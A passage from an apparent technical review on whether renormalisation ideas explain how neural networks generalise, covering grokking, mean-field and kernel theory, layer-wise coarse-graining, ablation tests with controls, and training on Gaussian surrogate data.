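Rubin and colleagues obtained these numbers by solving their equations, without training networks on modular addition. They compared the result with networks that Andrey Gromov studied in 2023, whose first-layer weights are cosines of the predicted form. This match supports the predicted features but does not test the two noise levels.

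The calculation also uses the whole addition table, which leaves no unseen examples, so it cannot show a delay between fitting and generalising. Rubin and colleagues went back to the linear-plus-cubic function for evidence of the delay, and trained networks on 600 examples for 7 million epochs. At a width of 700, the test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau. The extra peaks in the weights became more prominent as they reduced the width from 2,800 to 700.

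*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises how Neel Nanda and colleagues tracked grokking in a small transformer that learned modular addition. The transformer first memorised its training examples, then developed a Fourier algorithm alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers in a phase the researchers call cleanup. Test performance jumped only during cleanup, because until then the memorised solution had added noise to the general one.

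*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) describes the change from kernel learning to feature learning as the most promising explanation of grokking, and asks whether kernels fail because of modular addition itself. The equal eigenvalues suggest that they do, for fully connected networks with this input format. Nothing in an untrained network depends on the numerical order of the inputs, so its kernel stays the same when the values of the first and second numbers are relabelled separately. Any kernel with this symmetry gives all (m − 1)² modes the same eigenvalue.

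### The least unlikely way to learn a function

Solving such a loop for each new architecture is laborious. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate only how the required number of examples grows with the sizes of the input and the network. Suppose an untrained random network has probability e^(−E) of closely matching the correct function. Each training example can raise that probability by only a limited factor, so at a fixed ridge, the number of examples needed to learn the function grows at least in proportion to E.

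To estimate E, they look for the least unlikely way in which a random network could match the function. They consider three main patterns for the neurons in each layer:

- Gaussian process: the neurons learn no features.
- Gaussian feature learning: the neurons' inputs remain Gaussian but vary more along a useful feature.
- Specialisation: some neurons lock on to one particular feature.

When a network with two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, learns a cubic polynomial of one direction among d, E grows as d³ if both layers stay Gaussian. If M neurons in the second layer specialise on the direction, E is about Md + N₂/M. Each specialised neuron adds about d to E, but having more of them makes it easier for the output layer to build the cubic. E is smallest when M = √(N₂/d), where it is about √(N₂d). In a third solution, a few first-layer neurons specialise on the direction and the whole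 second layer responds weakly to the complete cubic, giving an E of about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

The table compares these estimates for d = 100 and N₂ = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Where the network finds the direction | E if N₁ = 100 | E if N₁ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (both layers Gaussian) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Second layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First layer | 464 | 2,154 |

Widening the first layer should therefore move the specialised neurons from the first layer to the second. In the experiments, the number of specialised first-layer neurons grew at about the predicted rate until specialisation moved to the second layer. When all the widths grow in proportion to d, the amount of data required should too, and the measured learning curves for different d lined up when plotted against P/d. A similar test with one hidden layer used a lenient criterion for success, under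 which an output containing a tenth of the correct function counted as learning.

These estimates are lower bounds for networks that have reached equilibrium. They don't predict training time, and gradient descent may take very long to learn a cubic with no linear part because its leap is high. The bound also becomes vacuous as the ridge goes to zero.

### What mean-field networks can learn

Infinite width might give a learner abilities that no real network has. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that in mean-field scaling it does not, at least for Bayesian learners. They also start from the probability that a random network matches the correct function y, but they measure the cost per neuron:

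s(y, ε) = −(1/N) · log(probability that a random network has error at most ε),  as N → ∞

Because the output is an average over neurons, a wide network can approximate a small one by containing many noisy copies of each of the small network's neurons. With one hidden layer, each neuron has some fixed chance of having weights close enough to those of the neuron it copies. The probability that all N neurons do so therefore shrinks exponentially with N, and the negative log probability per neuron approaches a constant.

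Their theorem covers functions of d bits and networks with a fixed number of layers. An infinitely wide mean-field network can learn such a function from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when a network of width polynomial in d can compute it to small error. Both conditions hold exactly when s is at most polynomial in d. Small networks can compute parity, so parity is learnable in this sense, though not with a fixed kernel.

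To turn an infinitely wide network into a small one, Vaintrob and Hänni select a limited number of its neurons and split their responses into eigenmodes. They keep the modes with eigenvalues above a cutoff λ₀, of which there are at most 1/λ₀. They replace the neurons' responses in the other modes with fresh Gaussian noise. They prove that this changes the output at every possible input by only a small amount, which shrinks as √λ₀.

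This is close to a proof of the sufficiency claim for these networks, since a limited set of coarse modes plus noise reproduces the learned function. But these are modes of the hidden neurons' responses, so the theorem does not justify discarding fine detail in the learned function itself. Vaintrob and Hänni also do not claim that practical training methods find the Bayesian solution, or that the number of modes to keep is small enough to be practical.

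### Where the noise is Gaussian

If training only rescales the kernel, the Gaussian-residual claim holds with a corrected variance. At a new input, the predictions of many sampled networks still follow a bell curve around their average.

In mean-field theory, the distribution of a typical neuron's weights can have several peaks, in which case it is not Gaussian. According to Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, the distribution around each peak becomes exactly Gaussian as the network and the input grow. The residual is then Gaussian only if the coarse description includes the features and records which neurons have them. This agrees with the Principles of Intelligence group's prediction that noise is Gaussian only after a coarse description has captured everything that generalises. Adding small corrections to the Gaussian limit cannot produce such a description, because those corrections describe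 the valley at zero, which a barrier separates from the Fourier features.

The memorised answers in a grokking network are a different kind of residual from the random one left by the starting weights. In the kernel calculation, the memorised answers are part of the average prediction and depend on which table entries were in the training set. Averaging many networks trained on the same entries would remove the random residual but keep the memorised answers.

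Specialised neurons can also be too rare to affect overall statistics. In the cubic example, a second layer of 10,000 neurons needs only about ten of them, and a histogram of all the layer's weights would look Gaussian with or without those ten.

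## Is each layer of a deep network a coarse-graining step?

The coarse and fine parts described so far are patterns in what a network has learned. Some of the earliest attempts to apply renormalisation to deep learning instead treated the network's layers as the coarse-graining steps. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values and produces one label, so each layer might discard some detail, as averaging spins in blocks does.

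### Stacked Boltzmann machines

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) worked out this idea for restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution from unlabelled examples. The visible spins v hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and connect to hidden spins h. The probability of any combination of v and h is proportional to e^(−E(v, h)), where the energy E depends on the connection strengths. Training adjusts these strengths until the distribution of the visible spins nearly matches that of the data. To make the network deeper, one trains a second machine on the hidden spins of the first, and so on.

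Kadanoff's variational form of renormalisation has similar ingredients. Suppose the original spins v of a magnet have probabilities proportional to e^(−H(v)). Kadanoff introduced a smaller set of new spins h, coupled them to the old ones through an adjustable function T(v, h), and summed over the old ones:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

H′ then describes the coarse spins. Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E, which turns the right-hand side into the sum of e^(−E(v, h)) over v. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution of the machine's hidden spins, so every such machine defines a coarse-graining step. The step is exact if, for every v,

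Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) = 1

With this choice of T, the condition holds when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly.

Removing every other spin from a chain with coupling J between neighbours leaves a chain with coupling J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². Starting from J = 1, four steps give couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Each step corresponds to one layer of a network. The coupling approaches zero because a chain has no large-scale order.

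Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of machines on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising magnet slightly above its critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins. Any hidden spin could connect to any spin in the layer below, but a penalty on the weights kept most connections close to zero. After training, each hidden spin depended on a compact patch of the magnet, and the patches grew larger from layer to layer. Nothing in the design marked which spins were neighbours, so the patches came from training. The 25 spins in the top layer were enough to reproduce the broad features of individual samples. However, the evidence is limited to the shapes of the patches and a few reconstructed samples, and Mehta and Schwab did not check whether the coupling changed from layer to layer as renormalisation predicts.

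*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) more directly compares the patterns generated by a machine trained on the Ising model with those from a renormalisation step. The correlations between hidden and visible spins were similar in some respects, but there were important differences. The comparison mostly covers one layer and one step, so it provides little evidence about repeated steps.

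### What should a layer keep?

The main objection in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) is that renormalisation requires someone to choose what the coarse description should predict, whereas a Boltzmann machine trains without any such target. Physicists usually choose to predict large-scale behaviour. For example, to predict whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid, one needs its temperature but not the positions of its roughly 10²³ particles. Lin and colleagues therefore compare renormalisation to supervised learning, where the labels determine what matters. A network that reads the value of a banknote can ignore the microprinting, but one that detects forgeries can't. Mehta and Schwab had acknowledged that what is relevant in classification depends on the task, and they limited their claim to training without labels.

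Lin and Tegmark also gave a mathematical counterexample, in which a coarse-graining step preserves the free energy but distorts the distribution. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H(v)) over all states. If a spin's two states have weights 3 and 1, for example, changing both weights to 2 leaves the sum at 4 but changes the odds from 3:1 to 1:1. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough. But their mapping requires the stronger condition above, which must hold for each v separately, and the counterexample violates it. They admitted that a typo in their first paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent and might have caused the misunderstanding.

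This reply answers the counterexample, but Schwab and Mehta chose not to discuss the objection about targets, and the exactness condition does not resolve it. Suppose the M hidden spins are fair coin tosses, independent of the data. Then e^T is 1/2^M for every combination of spins, so the sum over h is 1 and the step is exact, even though the hidden spins carry no information about the magnet. A restricted machine could not fit correlated data with such hidden spins, because its visible spins influence one another only through the hidden ones. But Mehta and Schwab's mapping holds for Boltzmann machines in general, so the mapping alone does not guarantee that the hidden spins are a useful summary.

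Lin and colleagues conceded that whether to call a procedure renormalisation is "ultimately a matter of semantics". For them, the open question is whether ideas such as fixed points can give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

### Following the kernel through depth

The book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin also treats depth as the direction of the flow, but for ordinary networks. In a very wide random network, the rule for computing each layer's kernel from the previous layer's resembles the renormalisation step K′ = R(K) for a magnet.

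Some networks use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, with no added constants. On average, this function halves the signal's squared size, so each layer multiplies K(x, x) by σ_w²/2, where σ_w² sets the size of the random weights. Over 20 layers, the squared size shrinks by a factof about a million if σ_w² = 1 and grows by a factor of about 3,300 if σ_w² = 3. It stays steady only at σ_w² = 2, which is why the initial weights need tuning. Any deviation from this value acts like a relevant parameter, because its effect grows with every layer.

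Even a tuned network loses information about its inputs. An angle of 90 degrees between two inputs shrinks to about 71 degrees after one layer and about 29 after ten. An angle of 10 degrees shrinks only to about 8 after ten layers. So random layers mainly bring very different inputs together, whereas averaging spins in blocks removes small differences first.

Networks of finite width depart from Gaussian behaviour, and the departure grows with depth. In a linear network, each hidden layer of N neurons contributes a random factor of variance 2/N. These factors multiply, so after L layers their product has a variance of about 2L/N. Across random networks, the output then follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. When the output has variance 1, its fourth cumulant is about 6L/N, which is 0.06 for ten layers of 1,000 neurons and roughly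 0.6 for ten layers of 100. The departure depends on depth divided by width, so doubling both leaves it about the same. Adding layers therefore makes the output less Gaussian, whereas a sum of independent random numbers becomes more Gaussian as terms are added.

*Renormalization Redux* compares this flow to the way some image networks combine curve detectors into cat detectors. But the calculations above use random weights, so the flow they describe exists before the network has learned any such detectors. The book's approach also requires the width to be much larger than the depth. *Renormalization Redux* expresses the hope that the ratio of depth to width in real networks is small enough for one or two corrections to suffice, but allows that the infinite-width limit may be too weak a starting point for interpreting the best current models.

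### Random networks as fields

Another approach defines the scale using the inputs instead of the layers. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner proposed it in 2021, and *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary, 2022) developed it further. Both papers treat the network's output f(x) as a field, like the temperature in a room, with the input x as the position. The field's statistics describe how the outputs at two, four or more inputs vary together across many networks with random weights. At infinite width, the correlations between pairs of outputs determine all the other statistics, and physicists call such a field free. At finite width, there are extra correlations among the outputs at four inputs, which correspond in the theory to interactions that weaken as the width grows.

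Halverson and colleagues varied the size of the region that the inputs occupy and adjusted the interactions so that the predictions stayed the same. Erbin and colleagues instead varied the resolution of the inputs. In a second version they kept the resolution fixed and varied σ_W, the spread of the random weights. For their networks with d input values, the kernel is, apart from a constant,

K(x, y) = σ_W² · exp(−σ_W² |x − y|² / 2d)

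Doubling σ_W has the same effect on this kernel as doubling all the distances between inputs, except that the output also gets larger. Networks with different weight spreads can therefore lie on a single renormalisation flow, so a calculation for one gives predictions for the others. Erbin and colleagues derived flow equations that do not require weak interactions and made some preliminary numerical checks.

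All of this concerns untrained networks with one hidden layer and an unusual exponential activation function, so depth plays no part. *Renormalization Redux* mentions related experiments on MNIST by Berman and colleagues, in which renormalised descriptions made much better predictions than the uncorrected infinite-width limit, but it expresses doubt that the improvement would extend far beyond MNIST.

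### A scale set by the data

Bayesian renormalisation defines scale by how well the data distinguish one value of a parameter from another, so it does not need a distance between inputs or neurons. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) combines this method, introduced in earlier papers, with the field description of networks.

The Fisher information F measures how strongly a small change in a parameter affects the distribution of the network's answers. P examples determine the parameter to within about 1/√(PF). With 10,000 examples, this uncertainty is 0.01 when F = 1 and 10 when F = 10⁻⁶. In the second case, if the parameter started as a random number of size about 1, the examples add almost nothing to our knowledge of it. One can coarse-grain a trained network by taking all parameters whose Fisher information is below a chosen threshold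 and either setting them to zero or redrawing them from their initial distribution. Repeating this with increasing thresholds gives a flow.

For a Gaussian process with ridge δ, this scale matches the one used to remove kernel modes. Each example provides λᵢ/δ of information about mode i, measured relative to the mode's initial spread, so P examples can determine the mode when λᵢ is well above δ/P.

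Howard and colleagues calculated the flow for trained networks of infinite width and any depth. For networks with one hidden layer and a particular cosine activation function, the flow exactly matched the ordinary renormalisation of a free field. They also trained and then coarse-grained a collection of very wide networks, and the results supported the calculation. In principle the method applies to any architecture, but they demonstrated it only in the Gaussian limit.

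### Training as renormalisation

Two works from 2026 look for renormalisation in networks that have finished training or are partway through it. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, consider fully connected networks and inputs whose probability density is proportional to

exp(−θ₁|x|² − θ₂|x|⁴ − … )

with a finite number of terms. They describe the outputs of the network's last feature layer by a distribution of the same form. Their theorem says that during training by simulated annealing, which adds random noise to the steps, the parameters of this distribution approach the fixed point that renormalisation gives for the inputs. They had previously proved a similar result for the Ising chain.

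The density of these simple inputs depends only on their distance from the origin, so two images with the same sum of squared pixel values are equally likely, whatever they show. The theorem also assumes that a fixed point exists and that certain correlations among the outputs stay the same throughout training, as renormalisation would require. The second assumption builds in much of the link to renormalisation that the theorem is supposed to establish. In the earlier result, the features approached the fixed point at zero coupling, where neighbouring spins are unrelated, so reaching that point is weak evidence that a network has extracted useful structure.

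*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, the October 2026 study of grokking, applies a blocking step to trained neurons. Its network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and learns addition modulo 97. The researchers used the loss to calculate a coupling between each pair of neurons. The coupling is large when the two respond to the same examples and affect the same answers. They arranged the neurons in a line with strongly coupled ones close together, then merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks.

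The closest 2.5 per cent of pairs on this line had 2.1 times the average coupling of the farthest 2.5 per cent, while a random order showed no trend. But the method puts strongly coupled neurons close together, so some decline with distance would probably appear even if the couplings were random. Shuffling the couplings before arranging the neurons would be a stricter control.

The researchers summarised the couplings by two averages, one for nearest neighbours and one for next-nearest neighbours, and fitted how these changed when they merged the neurons. They used the two fitted growth rates to predict five exponents that describe the onset of generalisation. Direct estimates, several of them from 30 training runs, agreed with the predictions to within 1 to 10 per cent. This is weaker evidence than five independent agreements would be, because all the predictions come from the same two growth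 rates. The researchers also had to make choices when estimating the exponents directly, including using a different range of epochs for each of three exponents.

One growth factor was negative, so a difference between two networks would change sign at every merge. The researchers attribute this to using only two averages. They measured only one merging step, so their results cannot show whether repeated steps lead to a fixed point. Exponents of this kind also describe continuous transitions, whereas the mean-field theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts a first-order transition for a similar network.

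### No built-in distance, and no agreed direction

Averaging neighbouring spins works because neighbours tend to agree, so the average keeps most of what matters at larger scales. Hidden neurons have no neighbours, since swapping any two of them, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Images provide distances between pixels, but Erbin and colleagues point out that for inputs in general, interactions between nearby points are an extra assumption with no evidence behind it. If the inputs are a person's age and income, for example, the distance between two people depends on the units. A related obstacle, which Mehta and Schwab noted in 2014, is that physicists usually apply renormalisation to systems with many symmetries, while the data in deep learning often have limited structure.

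Researchers also disagree about which way the flow runs. In an online discussion in 2025, Brill argued that it should run from fine to coarse, because a network compresses its input into a label and generalises by discarding irrelevant detail. Greenspan, of Principles of Intelligence, replied that this describes an input passing through the layers of a trained network, but that during training the network starts from a simple description of the data and adds structure, so the flow runs from coarse to fine. Greenspan added that the passage through the layers could also be seen as refinement, if later layers pick up more abstract details.

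Treating depth and training time as separate directions resolves part of this disagreement, but a conflict remains about training. Howard and colleagues describe training as adding detail, which coarse-graining approximately undoes, whereas Gong and Xia describe training as the coarse-graining itself. A coarse description also contains too little information to run renormalisation backwards. For example, if a block of four spins has an average of 0.5, any one of the four could be the single minus spin. In the Bayesian version, the training data supply the missing detail.

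The claim that networks learn coarse structure first is about how they change during training, so it could be true even if no layer performs a coarse-graining step.

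## How can one test whether a coarse description plus noise is enough?

One can test the sufficiency claim by splitting something in a trained network into a coarse part c and a residual r, changing r, and measuring how the error on new data changes. The same logic applies to training data, the images a diffusion model generates and a network's weights. The result depends on how one changes r, because deleting it, averaging over it and replacing it with Gaussian noise test different claims.

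### Three ways to change the residual

Suppose a neuron receives z = c + r, where c = 1 and r is +1 or −1 depending on the input, as if by coin toss. The rest of the network then applies some function to z. The table gives the average output after each operation.

| Function | r deleted | r averaged over | r replaced with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z⁴ | 1 | 8 | 10 |

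Deletion sets r to zero, which tests whether the coarse part works with no correction for the missing detail. This test is stricter than the sufficiency claim requires. In the second row, r is pure noise, but deleting it still halves the average output because the square depends on the size of r.

One can average over the residual r by running the network many times with values of r taken from other inputs and averaging the results. This keeps the size and shape of the residual but breaks its link to the input, so it directly tests whether the coarse description plus noise is enough. Of the three methods, it is the closest to renormalisation.

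Gaussian noise with the same covariance keeps only the size of the residual and the correlations between its parts. If borrowed residuals preserve the network's performance and Gaussian noise does not, the sufficiency claim holds and the Gaussian-residual claim fails. Borrowed residuals and Gaussian noise give the same result in the first two rows and differ only in the third, so equal performance is weak evidence for a Gaussian residual unless the later computation depends on more than the variance. The noise must also match the full covariance, because if two parts of the residual always cancel, independent noise of the right size in each part would add an error the network never had.

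To test the ordering claim, one has to repeat the measurement during training and see whether a few coarse patterns account for the network's performance early on, with finer ones becoming necessary later. The operations above don't test this because they use only a finished network.

### Lessons from removing parts of language models

Interpretability researchers call such operations ablation, and usually apply them to whole components of a network. The simplest version sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and may not be neutral for the network, and repeats its main experiments with the component's average output instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, so that an arbitrary choice does not exaggerate the damage. Gaussian noising differs from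 the Gaussian replacement described above because it adds noise to the numbers that represent the input words, without matching the covariance of a residual.

The choice of constant can change the result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their average in seven language models. The performance drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are close to zero, so the two methods are nearly equivalent, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ from zero.

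Replacing a component's output with an average, or with its value on another input, also leaves some information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes only what varies across the chosen set of inputs. For example, a component that signals "this is English" keeps that signal if every input is an English sentence, but would lose it if the inputs were a mixture of English and French.

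*Causal scrubbing* describes a method for testing explanations of networks by replacing internal values with values from other inputs. It gives an example where deleting a module is misleading. A network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2's output to zero makes the network use M3, so performance barely changes and M2 looks unimportant. Replacing M2's output with its value from another input supplies a wrong signal without triggering M3, and performance falls.

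### A score for the coarse description

A raw loss is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to place the coarse model on a scale between a trivial model and the full network:

score = (loss of trivial model − loss of coarse model) / (loss of trivial model − loss of full model)

For example, in a task with ten possible answers, a trivial model that gives each answer equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If the full network had a loss of 0.30 and the coarse model 0.40, the score would be (2.3 − 0.40)/(2.3 − 0.30) = 0.95. The score can exceed 1, which would mean that the residual was harming the network.

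A score of 0.95 can be misleading, since the coarse model's loss in this illustration is still a third higher than the full network's. The discrepancy is even larger in the kernel example used earlier, which has eigenvalues and squared coefficients of 1/i², 100 training examples and no ridge. The table shows the expected test error after deleting all but the first few modes of the learned function. The trivial model, which always outputs zero, has an error of 1.645.

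| Modes kept | Test error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.285 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.040 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| all | 0.024 | 1 |

Ten modes give a score of 0.95, but their error is four times that of the full learner. The first few modes account for most of the improvement over the trivial model, so the rest barely change the score. The losses are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

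The score also depends on the choice of trivial model. *Causal scrubbing* uses a baseline that shuffles the network's outputs among the inputs. If the network is confident, shuffling produces confident wrong answers, so the baseline's loss can be much higher than that of guessing. If that loss were 6 in the ten-answer illustration, giving every answer equal probability would score (6 − 2.3)/(6 − 0.3), or about 0.65, without using the input. *Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparison.

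### Controls

A high score could mean only that the network tolerates any kind of damage. As a control, one can remove a random part of equal size. If the random removal leaves a loss of 1.9 in the illustration, its score is 0.20, and the gap between 0.95 and 0.20 is evidence that the coarse part was well chosen.

A control that removes random directions is fairer if those directions match the fine part in variance rather than in number. Suppose the fine part consists of 90 directions out of 100 but holds only 5 per cent of the total variance. A random set of 90 directions would hold about 90 per cent, so removing it would do far more damage almost regardless of what the fine part contains.

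The study of syntactic agreement shows why a comparison with random units is needed. Replacing the values of the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical rule with an average reduced performance by 7.88 per cent on average. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82 per cent, so about three quarters of the apparent effect did not depend on which units the researchers chose.

Randomness can also serve as a control for the method that finds the coarse description. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while the fully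 trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One restricted version was partly trained, since its patterns could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions. Still, high scores on these tests do not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own patterns.

The sufficiency claim concerns generalisation, so we must score the coarse description on examples held out of training and choose the cutoff between coarse and fine on a separate set. Comparing training and test losses also helps. In a network that has memorised some false labels, removing the memorised part should raise the training loss and leave the test loss unchanged or lower.

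Testing on data from a shifted source, such as photographs taken in different lighting, can show that the residual was noise only under the original conditions. One problem Greenspan and colleagues hope to solve is that assumptions of independence and Gaussian noise fail under such shifts.

One also has to try several cutoffs to see whether the loss levels off well before the coarse description includes everything. The point where it levels off is a natural cutoff, but if the loss keeps falling with every added pattern, any cutoff is arbitrary. If the description fails the test, moving the cutoff may not help. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

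### Separation of scales as conditional independence

In terms of probability, separation of scales is conditional independence. Once we know the coarse variables and a few summary numbers for the fine detail, knowing the rest of that detail does not help us predict the outcome.

Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, for a given coarse description, changes to the irrelevant part move a chosen measurement by at most a small amount ε. Someone testing this has to specify both the measurement and ε in advance, since a detail can be irrelevant to one behaviour and decisive for another. Greenspan and colleagues treat a bound on every possible change as a stronger goal than a statement about probabilities, which allows rare exceptions.

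To measure a failure of conditional independence, one can train two predictors of the correct answer, one from c alone and one from c and r together, and compare their losses on held-out data:

gap = loss using c − loss using c and r

For ideal predictors and a loss equal to minus the log probability of the correct answer, the gap equals the information about the answer that r adds to c. If c leaves two answers equally likely and r settles which is right, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. Real predictors can miss some of this information. For example, r might contain the answer as the parity of 21 bits, which a kernel method would need hundreds of thousands of examples to learn. A gap of zero therefore shows only that r did not improve this predictor's predictions.

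Borrowed residuals can also show whether the size of the noise depends on the coarse part. In the temperature example, the one-minute ripple was stronger on hot afternoons. Shuffling the ripples across all readings gives some hot afternoons the faint ripple of a cool morning, whereas shuffling them only among hot afternoons preserves the link between temperature and ripple size. If only the shuffle across all readings does harm, the residual is still noise, but its size depends on the coarse part.

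Something similar happens in language models. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of a network's activation predicts about half of the autoencoder's error and over 90 per cent of the error's length. The first figure is ambiguous, because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, which makes some predictability automatic. The second is stronger evidence that the error is not just noise. If the error were noise independent of the reconstruction and equally likely to point in opposite directions, its length would be uncorrelated with the activation.

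Vaintrob and Hänni rely on a form of conditional independence when they replace the fine modes of a mean-field network with Gaussian noise. With the coarse coordinates of a neuron's response fixed, the replacement has little effect on any measurement that is bounded and changes smoothly with the response at p inputs. The average changes by at most

p · √λ₀ · s

Here λ₀ is the eigenvalue cutoff and s measures how strongly training pushes on the fine coordinates. Making λ₀ a hundred times smaller tightens the bound tenfold, but the coarse description may then need up to a hundred times as many modes.

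### Training the neurons one at a time

Dmitry and Lauren tested the mean-field prediction that neurons are independent given the function they jointly compute, which they call the background. They used a wide network with one hidden layer and two input values, so they could plot each hidden neuron's two incoming weights as a point on a plane. After ordinary training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape.

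They then froze the trained network and trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each from its own random start, on the difference between the correct answers and the frozen network's output. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When the frozen network behaved more like a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not line up with it.

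The failure with the wrong background shows that the agreement was not automatic. The experiment supports a version of the sufficiency claim in which the background is the coarse description and the exact weights of individual neurons are the residual. That residual is random but not Gaussian, since its distribution is shaped like a clover leaf. But the training data were unlimited, so the experiment does not test how a network generalises from a small sample. Deeper networks are also harder to treat this way, because the neurons in one layer depend on those in the next.

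*generalization and infinite width* explains this kind of independence by saying that neurons have jobs. The weight between two neurons is random, but its distribution depends on both their jobs, so independent neurons can still carry out an organised computation. The description fails when only a few neurons do a job. Suppose one replaces all 10,000 neurons in a layer with independent draws. If 1,000 of them do a job on average, that number varies by about 3 per cent from draw to draw, but if only ten do, it varies by about 30 per cent, and the new network may do the job badly.

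### Failures that average loss misses

A residual can affect every answer without changing the average loss. If removing it lowers the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, the average stays the same. Tests that borrow values from other inputs have the same weakness. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes false explanations that pass because their errors cancel. Comparing the outputs on each input before averaging would expose the cancellation.

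Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose the coarse model matches the full network except on one input in 10,000, where its loss is higher by 5. With the usual logarithmic loss, it assigns the correct answer for that input a probability about 150 times smaller than the full network does. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, and the score in the ten-answer illustration falls by 0.00025.

Korznikov and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns. The most common pattern appeared in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the patterns, nearly all of them common.

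A larger test set helps only up to a point. If the coarse model fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random inputs has a 37 per cent chance of missing the failure, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000. Researchers can do better by searching directly for the inputs on which the coarse model and the full network disagree most.

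## Do networks learn the coarse structure of data first?

With a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues set the order in which a network learns. Real networks change their kernels during training, so researchers have instead defined "coarse" structure as the simplest statistics of the inputs and tested whether networks learn it first.

### Means, covariances and higher orders

The mean of a set of images is the average brightness of each pixel, and the covariance measures how each pair of pixels varies together. Higher-order correlations involve three or more pixels at once, and the pairs do not determine them. Suppose an image has three pixels, each +1 or −1. The product of the three is always +1 in class A and always −1 in class B, and all images within a class are equally common. In both classes, every pixel averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated, so the classes have the same mean and covariance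 even though the three-pixel product separates them perfectly.

A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance. To build a surrogate dataset, researchers fit a Gaussian to each class of images and draw artificial images from it, which preserves each class's mean and covariance but removes all other structure. Using a surrogate applies the Gaussian-replacement test to the data instead of the network, and the residual is the higher-order correlations.

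### Training on surrogates

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained copies of the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on three surrogate versions of it. They tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 photographs and recorded how long each surrogate-trained copy performed as well as the one trained on the real data.

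| Training images | Statistics they share with CIFAR-10 | Steps with matching test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for each class | means and covariances | about 50 |
| Generative network for each class | these and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model (CIFAR-5m) | more of the higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

Fifty steps of 128 images cover about an eighth of the training set, and training ran for 200 full passes, so the Gaussian description holds only very briefly.

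Refinetti and colleagues used increasingly realistic generative models for the last two surrogates, because a theorem rules out any distribution whose cumulants end at the third order or later. Neither surrogate therefore stops at a definite order. The two probably have different third-order statistics, yet networks trained on them performed alike for hundreds of steps after their performance diverged from the Gaussian curve. They infer that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that stage.

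A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, showed the same order when retrained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the order does not depend on random starting weights. Such weights might have caused it, because a neuron that sums many pixels with random weights receives a nearly Gaussian input.

They also analysed a single neuron that separates two classes of points. Its boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout training. The line's direction depends at first on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics. The neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex function, so this bias differs from spectral bias.

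### Testing on surrogates

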